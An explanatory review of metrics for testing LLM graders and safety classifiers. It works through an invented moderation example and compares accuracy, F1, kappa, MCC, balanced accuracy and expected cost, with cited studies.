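Accuracy is calculated from every item in the test set, but recall is calculated only from the positives. Model A's accuracy of 93.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points either side. Its recall of 60% is based on only 100 harmful replies, so the margin is almost 10 points. The model could plausibly catch anywhere from half to nearly 70% of harmful replies.

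At 10% prevalence, recall has a weight of only 0.1 in accuracy, so a 10-point error in recall shifts accuracy by one point. Accuracy can therefore have a narrow margin of error even when the estimate of recall is imprecise. Measuring recall closely takes a much larger test set than measuring accuracy. If recall is around 60%, researchers need about 370 positives to measure it to within 5 points. That takes a random sample of about 3,700 items at 10% prevalence and about 37,000 at 1%. A hundred items would be enough to measure an accuracy of 93% to within 5 points.

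The usual margin, 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), breaks down when there are few items or the rate is near 0% or 100%. The sycophancy grader of Bhattacharjee and colleagues caught all 131 replies that people had marked, so the formula gives a margin of zero, as if its recall were certain to be perfect. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 1:

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

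where a is the observed rate, n is the number of items behind it and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the sycophancy grader it runs from 97.2% to 100%. For PolyGuard's 3 out of 33 unsafe replies in the child-exploitation category it runs from about 3% to 24%, and for Qwen3Guard's 29 out of 33 from about 73% to 95%.

Both formulas treat the items as independent draws from a larger population. Madeyski and colleagues object to this for literature screening. They argue that if people and the model have judged every article in a review, the counts describe the whole review and there is no sampling error. Intervals make sense when researchers label a random sample to decide whether a model should screen the rest, but even then the abstracts are unlikely to be independent. For that case, Madeyski and colleagues recommend drawing many smaller samples from the labelled data, without replacement,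 and looking at how much the measures vary across them.

Their argument holds if the question is how well a model did on one particular review. But for someone choosing a model for the next review, testing on more articles from the same review does little to reduce uncertainty about how it will do there. In the software engineering data, the models' average recall was 28% in one review and 86% in another.

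## Which way the model errs: precision, recall and F1

Accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes, but not on their direction. In the invented example of 1,000 chatbot replies, Model A misses 40 harmful replies and flags 30 harmless ones. If it missed 30 harmful replies and flagged 40 harmless ones, with the same 60 true positives and 870 true negatives, its accuracy would still be 93%, but its recall would rise from 60% to 66.7% and its precision would fall from 66.7% to 60%.

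A false positive is a reply that only the model flagged, and a false negative is one that only people flagged, so swapping the two counts is the same as swapping the model and the people. A measure that stays the same after this swap cannot show whether the model or the people say yes more often. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that F1, Cohen's kappa and MCC all have this limitation. They recommend that researchers who test graders publish the four counts, or at least precision and recall, because a grader's strictness or leniency is often the most useful thing to know about it.

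### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

The legal grader in *Beyond Case Law* and the sycophancy grader of Bhattacharjee and colleagues differ in accuracy by less than four points, but almost all of one grader's errors are false positives and almost all of the other's are false negatives.

| | Sycophancy grader | Legal grader |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "yes" | The reply agrees inappropriately | The answer is correct |
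| Accuracy | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| False positives, share of all items | 8.0% | 0.9% |
| False negatives, share of all items | 0% | 10.8% |
| Precision | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| Recall | 100% | 85.0% |
| F1 | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Items people marked yes | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| Items the grader marked yes | 51.8% | 62.1% |

Because these errors do not cancel out, the sycophancy grader overstates the amount of sycophancy by 8 points, and the legal grader understates the share of correct answers by almost 10. This difference between the graders is even harder to see from F1 than from accuracy, since their F1 scores are 0.3 points apart.

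If each of the sycophancy grader's 24 errors had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 24 going the same way would be about 1 in 8 million. All three people had said no on 18 of the 24 replies, so most of the errors were not close calls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the grader uses a somewhat broader definition of inappropriate agreement than people do.

GPT-4o, the legal grader, graded its own answers against official ones from South Korea's National Fire Agency, yet it was stricter than the human raters. Most of the answers it wrongly rejected gave more specific detail than a short official answer, and it penalized them for the extra detail. The few it wrongly accepted were generic and left out something necessary, such as the name of the ministry concerned.

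A grader that does a similar job can be too lenient instead. Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, used a Brazilian model, Sabiá-4, to mark open-ended answers to university entrance exams. It matched one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 yes/no criteria, close to the legal grader's 88.3%, but its main error was accepting what people rejected. Santos and colleagues prefer this kind of error in a benchmark that ranks models, but its advantage is doubtful. Both kinds narrow the gaps between models, since leniency helps the models with the most wrong answers and strictness hurts those with the most right answers. If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, neither changes the expected ranking.

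Graders can also err in different directions on the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested four models as judges of whether replies violate human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged compliant replies, and ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed about 14 or 20 violations for every false alarm, depending on the prompt, and about 5 when the prompt included worked examples.

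A grader that misses most items of one class can still have high accuracy if that class is rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge comments that models had written to help students fix faulty Python programs. The graders typically accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. With rates of exactly 96% and 25%, a grader would have an accuracy of about 90.7%, while one that accepted every comment would score about 92.5%.

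Whether a reported rate is too high or too low also depends on prevalence, because a lenient grader has few chances to accept a wrong answer if nearly all answers are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect grader's raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high, and that researchers can correct for this.

### What precision and recall measure

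A person harmed by a missed reply cares about recall, the share of harmful replies that the model flags. A moderator who has to read every flagged reply, or a user whose harmless message the system blocks, cares about precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful.

Model A has the higher precision, 66.7% against 45%, and Model B has the higher recall, 90% against 60%. Moderators using A would read 90 replies, 30 of them harmless, and miss 40 harmful ones. With B they would read 200 replies, 110 of them harmless, and miss 10 harmful ones.

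Neither precision nor recall is a good main metric alone, because a model that flags everything has 100% recall, and one that flags only the most obvious case may have 100% precision. A safety team may still reasonably put recall first, which Collot and colleagues mention as a reason to look at the separate error rates even when choosing graders by balanced accuracy.

Unlike recall, precision depends directly on prevalence:

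precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)),

where p is the share of positives. The numerator is the share of all items that are true positives, and the second term in the denominator is the share that are false positives. As positives become rarer, true positives become rarer too, while false alarms hardly change because almost every item is still negative. In the table, both models keep the recall and specificity that they had in the original example.

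| Share of harmful replies | Precision, Model A | Precision, Model B | F1, Model A | F1, Model B | F1, always "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 88.0% | 73.5% | 89.0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 45.0% | 63.2% | 60.0% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 6.9% | 24.5% | 12.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Suppose a service produces a million replies a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. Model A would catch 600 harmful replies and flag 33,300 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be right, although its accuracy would be 96.6%. It could still be useful as a first filter, because harmful replies would be about 18 times as common among its flags as among all replies. But it would be poorly suited to blocking replies automatically. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.06% of harmless replies, instead of 3.3%.

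A classifier with high recall and specificity can still have low precision when positives are rare. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, describe a fraud detector with 99% recall and 99% specificity. If 1 in 1,000 transactions is fraudulent, 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

Researchers who test a detector on a balanced set should therefore use the expected prevalence to calculate the precision they report. Like reweighted accuracy, this estimate holds only if recall and specificity stay the same in real use.

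### F1

F1 combines precision and recall, and papers often report it in place of accuracy when positives are rare. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, rewrites it in a way that makes the comparison with accuracy easier:

1 − F1 = (FN + FP) / (human "yes" count + model "yes" count).

1 − F1 is the total number of errors, FN + FP, divided by the combined number of yes answers from the humans and the model, whereas 1 − accuracy divides the same total by the number of items, N. For Model A, 1 − F1 is 70/(100 + 90), or 36.8%, so F1 is 63.2%.

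True negatives have no effect on F1. If the test set included another 9,000 harmless replies and Model A labelled them all correctly, its accuracy would rise from 93% to 99.3%, but its F1 would stay at 63.2%.

F1 also changes with the choice of positive class, as it did for Model A. The grader of student feedback with the typical error rates that Jain and colleagues found has an F1 of 95.0% if "valid" is the positive class and 28.7% if "invalid" is. The first score is high mostly because valid comments are common, and the second is low because the grader is bad at finding invalid ones. Readers need to know which class is positive to interpret an F1 score.

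If a share p of the items are positive, a model that always says yes gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), because its recall is 100% and its precision is p. This is 18.2% when 10% of the items are positive, 66.7% when half are and 88.9% when 80% are. An F1 of 70% can therefore be a good result on one test set and worse than always saying yes on another. Ferrer warns against comparing F1 scores between datasets with different shares of positive items, which amounts to comparing scores on two different measures.

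Ferrer also shows that if two models make the same number of errors on the same test set, the one that says yes more often has the higher F1. This is because 1 − F1 equals the number of errors divided by the total number of yes answers from the model and the human judges. If Model A's 70 errors were all false alarms, its F1 would be 74.1%. If they were all misses, it would be 46.2%. Ferrer finds it odd to reward a model for saying yes more often. Someone who wants the model to find more positives can instead give misses more weight than false alarms.

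*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) shows how this can matter in practice. A small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, judged whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the researchers varied how many ended in "yes". The model judged the same 200 answers each time, of which people had accepted 113. The accuracy and F1 figures are calculated from the published error counts.

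| Examples ending in yes / no | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 / 2, first set | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 / 2, second set | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 3 / 1 | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 74.4% |
| Always yes, no model | 87 | 0 | 56.5% | 72.2% |

With three "yes" examples, the grader accepted 86% of the answers, while people accepted 56.5%. This version had the highest F1 of the four but only the third-highest accuracy. Always saying yes also gives a higher F1 than either version with balanced examples. With only 200 answers, small differences between the rows could be luck, but the increase from 33 wrongly accepted answers to 66 is too large to be luck. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the grader wrongly accepted 52 answers and wrongly rejected 13 when three of the examples were "yes".

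The experiment used only one set of examples for each unbalanced mix, and the yes-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. The researchers therefore checked the result with single examples, and "yes" examples again gave higher scores on average. A language model settled the 30 cases in which the two human annotators disagreed.

F1's defenders reply that ignoring true negatives is right for some tasks. In a document search, almost every document is irrelevant, and a search engine deserves no credit for correctly leaving out millions of them. Hand and colleagues give this as a reason to choose F1. *F* (2020), which proposes a rescaled version of F1, makes the same case for fraud detection and for matching records between databases. Even *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015), which lists seven flaws in the metric, accepts that F1 is reasonable if only one class is of interest.

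This defence is convincing for search tasks, including finding harmful messages among many harmless ones. It does not apply well to a grader whose verdicts researchers turn into a pass rate, because a correct "no" then matters as much as a correct "yes". It also does not justify giving precision and recall equal weight.

Researchers can change that weight by using a more general score, Fβ. In Ferrer's form, a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm, so it counts four times as much in F2. In *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) defend ranking models by Fβ scores. They prove that as β goes from zero to infinity, the ranking by precision changes into the ranking by recall with as few swaps between models as possible.

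However, they found that F1's ranking of models is often far from halfway between the precision and recall rankings. When positives are very rare, F1 ranks models almost as precision does, and when they are very common, it ranks them almost as recall does. For example, F1 ranks model A above model B if fewer than about 12.6% of replies are harmful, and B above A if more are. In a medical imaging contest with 16 entries, the halfway point between the two rankings was at a β of about 0.43, which gives precision more weight than F1 does.

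### Expected cost

Researchers can avoid choosing between precision and recall by weighting each type of error by how bad it is, as in the cost model of Flores and colleagues. If a miss is as bad as k false alarms, the total cost is k × FN + FP, and dividing by the number of items gives the expected cost per item. Using accuracy amounts to setting k to 1, which Hand and colleagues also consider wrong for most problems.

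If one miss is as bad as k false alarms, Model A's errors on the original 1,000 replies are as bad as 40k + 30 false alarms, and Model B's are as bad as 10k + 110. The two are equal when 30k = 80, so B is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 2.7 false alarms. The table gives these totals, including those for the two rules that need no model.

| Cost of one miss (k) | Model A | Model B | Never flag | Flag everything |
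|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 120 | 100 | 900 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 200 | 900 |
| 3 | 150 | 140 | 300 | 900 |
| 10 | 430 | 210 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 4,030 | 1,110 | 10,000 | 900 |

If a miss counts k times as much as a false alarm, never flagging anything gives the lowest weighted error when k is below 0.5, Model A when k is between 0.5 and about 2.7, Model B from there to 79, and flagging everything above 79. Ferrer recommends dividing a model's weighted error by that of the better constant rule, so a result above 1 means that the model does worse than always giving the same answer. Model B scores 1.2 when k is 1 and 0.23 when k is 10.

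The break-even point depends on prevalence. If 1% of replies are harmful instead of 10%, B is better only if a miss is worse than about 29 false alarms, because there are many more harmless replies for it to flag wrongly. Researchers can account for this by calculating expected cost with the error rates from the test and the prevalence they expect in practice. Balanced accuracy also weights the two kinds of error, but it derives the weights from the class mix. At 10% prevalence it counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if researchers would weight them differently.

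Ferrer argues that expected cost should replace F1 and MCC, and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks. But someone has to set the cost of each kind of error, which can be difficult. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh these outcomes differently, so no single cost ratio is right for all of them.

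Researchers comparing two models can avoid deciding exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss by reporting the break-even point, which is the difference in false alarms divided by the difference in misses. In the software engineering review with 9,695 articles, GPT-4o kept 1,530 more irrelevant articles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but missed 296 fewer relevant ones. GPT-4o is therefore better if missing one relevant article is worse than reading 1,530/296, or about 5.2, irrelevant ones. Most reviewers could make that judgement even if they could not give an exact ratio.

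The cost of an error can also vary between items. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that even approximate costs are more informative than assuming that all errors are equally bad. In its example, if annotators split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either label is defensible, but if they agree 10–0, a wrong label is a clear failure. The size of the majority can then serve as the cost. However, it measures how clear the case is, not how harmful the comment is. A threat that some annotators fail to recognise could do more damage than an insult that all of them recognise.

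### Ability and readiness to say yes

A model may make one-sided errors because it distinguishes the classes poorly or because it predicts "yes" too readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two causes. It assumes that each item gives the model some strength of evidence for "yes", that this evidence is stronger on average for positive items, and that the model predicts "yes" whenever the evidence is above a threshold. The distance between the two classes' averages represents how well the model distinguishes them, and the position of the threshold represents how readily it predicts "yes".

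If the evidence in both classes follows a normal curve with the same spread, two numbers can be calculated from recall and the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the classes apart. The model leans neither way if the criterion is 0, and towards yes if it is negative.

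Model A has a d′ of 2.09 and a criterion of 0.79, so it leans towards not flagging replies. Model B has a d′ of 2.45 and a criterion of −0.06. B's higher d′ means it is somewhat better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones, although its accuracy is lower. If B's developers raised its threshold until its recall fell to A's 60%, the theory predicts about 13 false alarms, compared with A's 30, and an accuracy of 94.7%. Adjusting B might therefore be better than choosing A for its accuracy.

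In the experiment with video questions, the grader's d′ was 0.84 with the yes-heavy examples and between 0.43 and 0.93 with the other three sets. Its criterion was −1.12 with the yes-heavy examples and between −0.16 and −0.08 with the others. The examples evidently changed how readily the grader said yes, but there is no sign that they improved its ability. Using three "no" examples out of four did not make the grader stricter than people. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards yes, so the "no" examples only cancelled this tendency.

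The same distinction matters for the conflicting results on language models' grammar judgements. Dentella and colleagues (2023) found that models said yes too often when judging single sentences, which may mean they lacked a human-like grasp of grammar. Hu and colleagues found that models scored highly on pairs of sentences, which suggests that the models could tell the sentences apart and that the yes/no question had mainly measured a poorly placed threshold for saying yes.

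Signal detection theory explains how both results can be true. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and a strong bias towards yes, with a criterion of −1.5. On a balanced set of single sentences, it would accept 99% of the good ones and 69% of the bad ones, for an accuracy of 65%. Given pairs of one good and one bad sentence, it would pick the good one 92% of the time, because a comparison needs no threshold. The paired result is therefore a better measure of what the model can distinguish.

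The graders of student feedback show a similar pattern. Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other grader, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, fewer than any other. Its d′ is about 1.07. A grader that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has almost the same d′, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was apparently stricter but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

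Developers can shift the threshold of a grader that gives only yes/no verdicts by rewording its instructions or by combining several graders. Jain and colleagues combined their 14 graders in two ways. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment when at least four graders voted "invalid" raised that to 30.9%, while 95.5% of the valid comments were still accepted.

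## Single numbers proposed in place of accuracy

One of models A and B has higher precision and the other has higher recall, so those measures do not settle which model to choose. People choosing among a dozen graders usually want a single number. Researchers have proposed several replacements for accuracy, but they rank the two models differently.

The table applies these metrics to the invented test, in which 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The last column gives the share of harmful replies above which Model B scores higher, if both models' recall and specificity stay the same.

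| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always "not harmful" | B scores higher above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 23% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.3% | 88.9% | 50.0% | any share |
| Youden's J | 0.567 | 0.778 | 0 | any share |
| Macro-F1 | 79.6% | 76.5% | 47.4% | 15% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.593 | 0.538 | 0 | 15% |
| MCC | 0.594 | 0.583 | undefined | 11% |
| PABAK | 0.860 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 23% |

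At 10% prevalence, only balanced accuracy and J, which are the same measure on two scales, rank B first. Macro-F1, kappa and MCC rank A first, but their rankings reverse as harmful replies become more common.

### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

J = recall + specificity − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, whatever the class mix, so it equals the accuracy a model would have on an evenly split test set. Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1, is 0 for any model whose answers are unrelated to the labels, including one that always gives the same answer.

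In the child-exploitation category of the Arabic safety study, PolyGuard had a higher accuracy than Qwen3Guard but a lower balanced accuracy (53.4% compared with 76.1%).

Half of the score now depends on the positive items, however few there are. For Model A, this widens the 95% margin of error from ±1.6 points to ±4.8.

Balanced accuracy also depends on how readily a model says yes. Among the graders of student feedback that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 60.5% for a typical grader, although the two have almost the same d′. With a better threshold for saying yes, the typical grader could reach about 70%. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that gives the highest J on labelled items kept separate from the final test.

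### The hidden cost ratio

Balanced accuracy contains a judgement about how bad each error is. Writing out its shortfall from 100% makes this visible:

1 − balanced accuracy = ½ × [FN / (pN) + FP / ((1 − p)N)]

Each miss adds 1/(2pN) to the shortfall and each false alarm adds 1/(2(1 − p)N), so one miss weighs as much as (1 − p)/p false alarms. That is 9 false alarms at 10% prevalence and 99 at 1%. At 50% the two errors weigh the same, and at 80% a miss weighs a quarter as much as a false alarm.

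The same result follows from the cost model of Flores and colleagues. Setting c, the cost of a wrong "yes", equal to p gives an average cost of 2p(1 − p)(1 − balanced accuracy), which is 0.039 for Model A and 0.020 for Model B. Choosing by balanced accuracy is therefore the same as choosing by average cost, with the cost ratio set by the class mix of the test set.

Balanced accuracy weights misses against false alarms by prevalence alone, regardless of how harmful each error is. Suppose a safety team decides that one miss is as bad as 10 false alarms. The break-even point is 2.7 false alarms per miss at 10% prevalence and about 29 at 1%, so Model B is the better choice at 10% and Model A at 1%. Balanced accuracy ranks B first at both. It would also give missing a rare formatting fault the same weight as missing an equally rare death threat.

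Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, made this objection to using J to set thresholds on medical tests. Smits doubts that the cost ratio implied by J matches what decision makers want, and points out that the ratio changes with prevalence. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, another paper on medical tests, describes J as a fair summary when the two kinds of error cost about the same. If that means the cost of a single error, the description is right only when about half of the people tested have the disease.

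Collot and colleagues instead consider graders that measure how often each of several models misbehaves, where nobody acts on an individual flag. A single miss then matters less than whether the grader ranks the models correctly, which their simulation tests.

### Macro-F1

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with each answer as the positive class:

macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)]

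Model A's two scores are 63.2% and 96.1%, which average to 79.6%. Model B's are 60.0% and 92.9%, which average to 76.5%. Averaging removes two of F1's faults, because the result doesn't depend on which class counts as positive and it includes the true negatives.

Collot and colleagues object that the two F1 scores averaged in macro-F1 still change with prevalence. With the same recall and specificity, model B has a macro-F1 of 88.9% on an evenly split set and 76.5% at 10% prevalence. Macro-F1 also has no fixed value for a model without skill. On the 1,000 replies, always answering "not harmful" scores 47.4% and always answering "harmful" scores 9.1%, so a reader needs to know the class mix to tell how much better a score of 60% is than no skill. Both constant answers have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

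### Cohen's kappa

Kappa starts from the fact that two sides can match by luck. Suppose people say yes to a share p of the items and the model says yes to a share r. If the two were unrelated, they would match on a share

chance agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

of the items. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance to 100% that the model covers:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

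Model A flags 9% of the replies and people flag 10%, so chance agreement is 82.8%. Model A's accuracy is 93%, so its kappa is (0.930 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or 0.593. Model B flags 20%, which lowers chance agreement to 74%, but its accuracy is also lower, and its kappa is 0.538.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa in this kind of test. Collot and colleagues argue that it measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answer is known. Madeyski and colleagues would likewise reserve it for comparing two sets of judgements that may both be wrong. But Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside accuracy, and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, want it to be the main number reported for graders. The right answer is known less often than Collot and colleagues assume, because the reference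 label is often one person's judgement or the majority vote of three.

Kappa's more serious problem is that it depends on prevalence. Model B's kappa is 0.778 when half of the replies are harmful, 0.538 when 10% are and 0.112 when 1% are, even though its recall and specificity stay the same. Kappas from test sets with different proportions of harmful replies are therefore no more comparable than accuracies are.

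On an evenly split test set, the choice between accuracy, kappa and J hardly matters. Chance agreement is 50% whatever the model's yes-rate, so kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1, as does J.

### The kappa paradox and PABAK

When nearly all labels are the same, chance agreement approaches 100%, and kappa can be zero or negative even when the model and the human judges almost always agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

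In an extreme case described by Norman and colleagues, the usual software for running *RewardBench* on graders puts the better reply first in every pair, so the correct answer is always "first". Chance agreement then equals accuracy, so kappa is 0 for every grader, however good. When the order was shuffled, their 21 graders had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the steps in logs of AI agents doing scientific tasks, and three experts checked a sample of the labels. Pairs of experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but the overall kappa was 0.067 because the experts marked nearly all the labels correct. The paper therefore also reports prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which was 0.853.

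PABAK replaces the calculated chance agreement with a fixed one. With k possible labels it is

PABAK = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which for yes/no labels is 2 × accuracy − 1. Despite the name, the formula contains neither the prevalence nor either side's yes-rate. Madeyski and colleagues call it a centred version of accuracy and see no circumstances in which it is useful. Its defenders include *RupeeBias* (2026), which audits the economic advice that language models give in India, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which examines graders. Both leave kappa out because their labels are heavily skewed.

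PABAK's defenders are right that a kappa near zero does not mean frequent disagreement. But PABAK adds nothing to a raw agreement figure printed beside it, and it can make a weak result look as if someone had corrected it. In the invented example, always answering "not harmful" gets a PABAK of 0.80. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), on simulated legal proceedings, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between its automatic grader and people. For a yes/no question, a PABAK of 0.70 is an accuracy of 85%, which a constant answer reaches whenever the rarer label makes up at most 15% of the items.

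PABAK can be high even when two experts never agree that a label is wrong. In the agent study, one pair of experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 labels, with a PABAK of 0.976 and a kappa of −0.006. Those figures are possible only if the experts disagreed on five labels and never both marked the same label as wrong. PABAK was high because they rarely objected to any label, but their few objections never coincided, which made kappa negative. Readers need the four counts to see that this sample contains almost no evidence on whether experts can recognise a bad label.

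### A kappa that does not follow from its chance level

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from their 21 graders on three benchmarks. In one of these, MT-Bench, people compared pairs of chatbot replies and could choose either reply or call a tie. Every grader's accuracy on MT-Bench was between 33.8 and 41.3 points above its kappa, and Norman and colleagues treat this gap as the amount by which accuracy overstates a grader's ability.

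The paper's explanation is arithmetically wrong. The paper assumes a chance level of about one third, for three equally common labels, and states that an accuracy of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. At that chance level, kappa would be between 0.70 and 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 at 85% accuracy would require chance agreement of about 71%.

The gap between 85% accuracy and a kappa of 0.48 probably arises partly because the two numbers cover different items. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that people called ties from the accuracy calculation, but apparently include them in kappa. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs. Omitting the ties would then account for about 20 of the 37 points between the two numbers, and the correction for chance would account for the other 17.

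The paper also says, wrongly, that balanced labels raise chance agreement. For a given number of labels, chance agreement is lowest when both sides use each label equally often. On *RewardBench*, with two labels and a shuffled order, kappa should be close to 2 × accuracy − 1, so the gap between accuracy and kappa should be close to the grader's error rate. The graders' average error rate was 8.8% and the average gap was 10.2 points. Kappa adds little on such a test for readers who already know that guessing scores 50%.

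### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC is the ordinary correlation between the model's answers and the reference labels, with yes as 1 and no as 0:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is 0.594 for Model A (51,000/85,855) and 0.583 for Model B (70,000/120,000). It is also the geometric mean of J and a matching quantity for the model's own answers, which is precision plus the share of the model's "no" answers that are right, minus 1. Model B has the higher J, 0.778 against 0.567, but its low precision lowers the second quantity to 0.438, against 0.623 for Model A. MCC therefore penalises a model that gives many false alarms, which balanced accuracy may not.

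Madeyski and colleagues recommend MCC because it uses all four counts and is close to zero for a model that guesses. A later study of article screening, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), adopted it on their advice. MCC changes with prevalence, as Baygin and colleagues point out, although Madeyski and colleagues call it unbiased. Model B's MCC is 0.778 when half of the replies are harmful and 0.230 when 1% are. MCC also doesn't account for how serious each type of error is, unlike the weighted version that Madeyski and colleagues used for screening. It is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer, because the denominator is zero. Rao and Callison-Burch advise researchers to mark such cases as not available and print the counts, because dropping them or scoring them as zero would hide the problem.

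Many papers report MCC under other names. Rao and Callison-Burch show that five coefficients are equal on yes/no data: MCC, the phi coefficient, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation and Kendall's tau-b. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's calculated on ranks, and replacing two distinct values by their ranks only shifts and stretches the scale, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Kendall's coefficient compares items in pairs. A pair raises the coefficient if it joins a true positive to a true negative, and lowers it if it joins a false positive to a false negative. For Model A, 60 × 870 = 52,200 pairs raise it and 30 × 40 = 1,200 lower it. The difference, 51,000, is the numerator of MCC, and the denominators also match.

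A table that reports three of these coefficients therefore gives only one piece of evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch present this mainly as a mistake to avoid. None of the 24 papers in their audit clearly makes it, because the papers that report several correlations mostly do so for graded scores, where the coefficients can differ.

Kappa, which is not part of this group, has the same numerator as MCC apart from a factor of 2. It is never further from zero than MCC, and the two are equal when the model and the humans say yes equally often. Model A flags 9% of the replies and the humans flag 10%, and its MCC and kappa differ by 0.001. Model B flags 20%, and its MCC and kappa differ by 0.045. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reading this gap as a sign that the yes-rates differ.

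The gap between kappa and MCC is a crude measure of drift. In one of their own examples, people say yes to 50% of the items and the model to 60%, a mismatch as large as Model B's, yet kappa is 0.400 and MCC 0.408, a gap of only 0.008. Reporting the two yes-rates is simpler and shows both the size and the direction of the mismatch.

### Testing the measures on the choice of a grader

Collot and colleagues support balanced accuracy with two pairs of graders from their own company's data, each tested on 1,000 labelled items. One pair looked for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the items. The other checked the format of replies, and 20% of the items were positive. The kappa and MCC values in the table were calculated from the published counts.

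| | Safety, flags more | Safety, flags fewer | Format, flags more | Format, flags fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 68.1% | 70.7% | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| Kappa | 0.379 | 0.416 | 0.298 | 0.286 |
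| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.353 | 0.408 |

In both cases, the grader that flags more has higher balanced accuracy, and the one that flags fewer has higher accuracy. Collot and colleagues call the grader with the higher balanced accuracy the correct choice. In the safety case, that grader catches 16 more violations but also raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is worse than four false alarms. Balanced accuracy here weights a miss as heavily as 11 false alarms. The format case is weaker evidence, because a difference of 10 items caught out of 200 could be luck, and the grader that flags fewer made no false alarms.

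To compare the measures on more than two cases, Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario had five imaginary models that misbehave at different true rates, between 1% and 50%, and three graders with randomly drawn recall and false-alarm rates. They defined the best grader as the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order, then checked how often each measure, calculated on a separate labelled set, ranked that grader first.

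| Measure used to choose | Picked the best grader | Average loss in correctly ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

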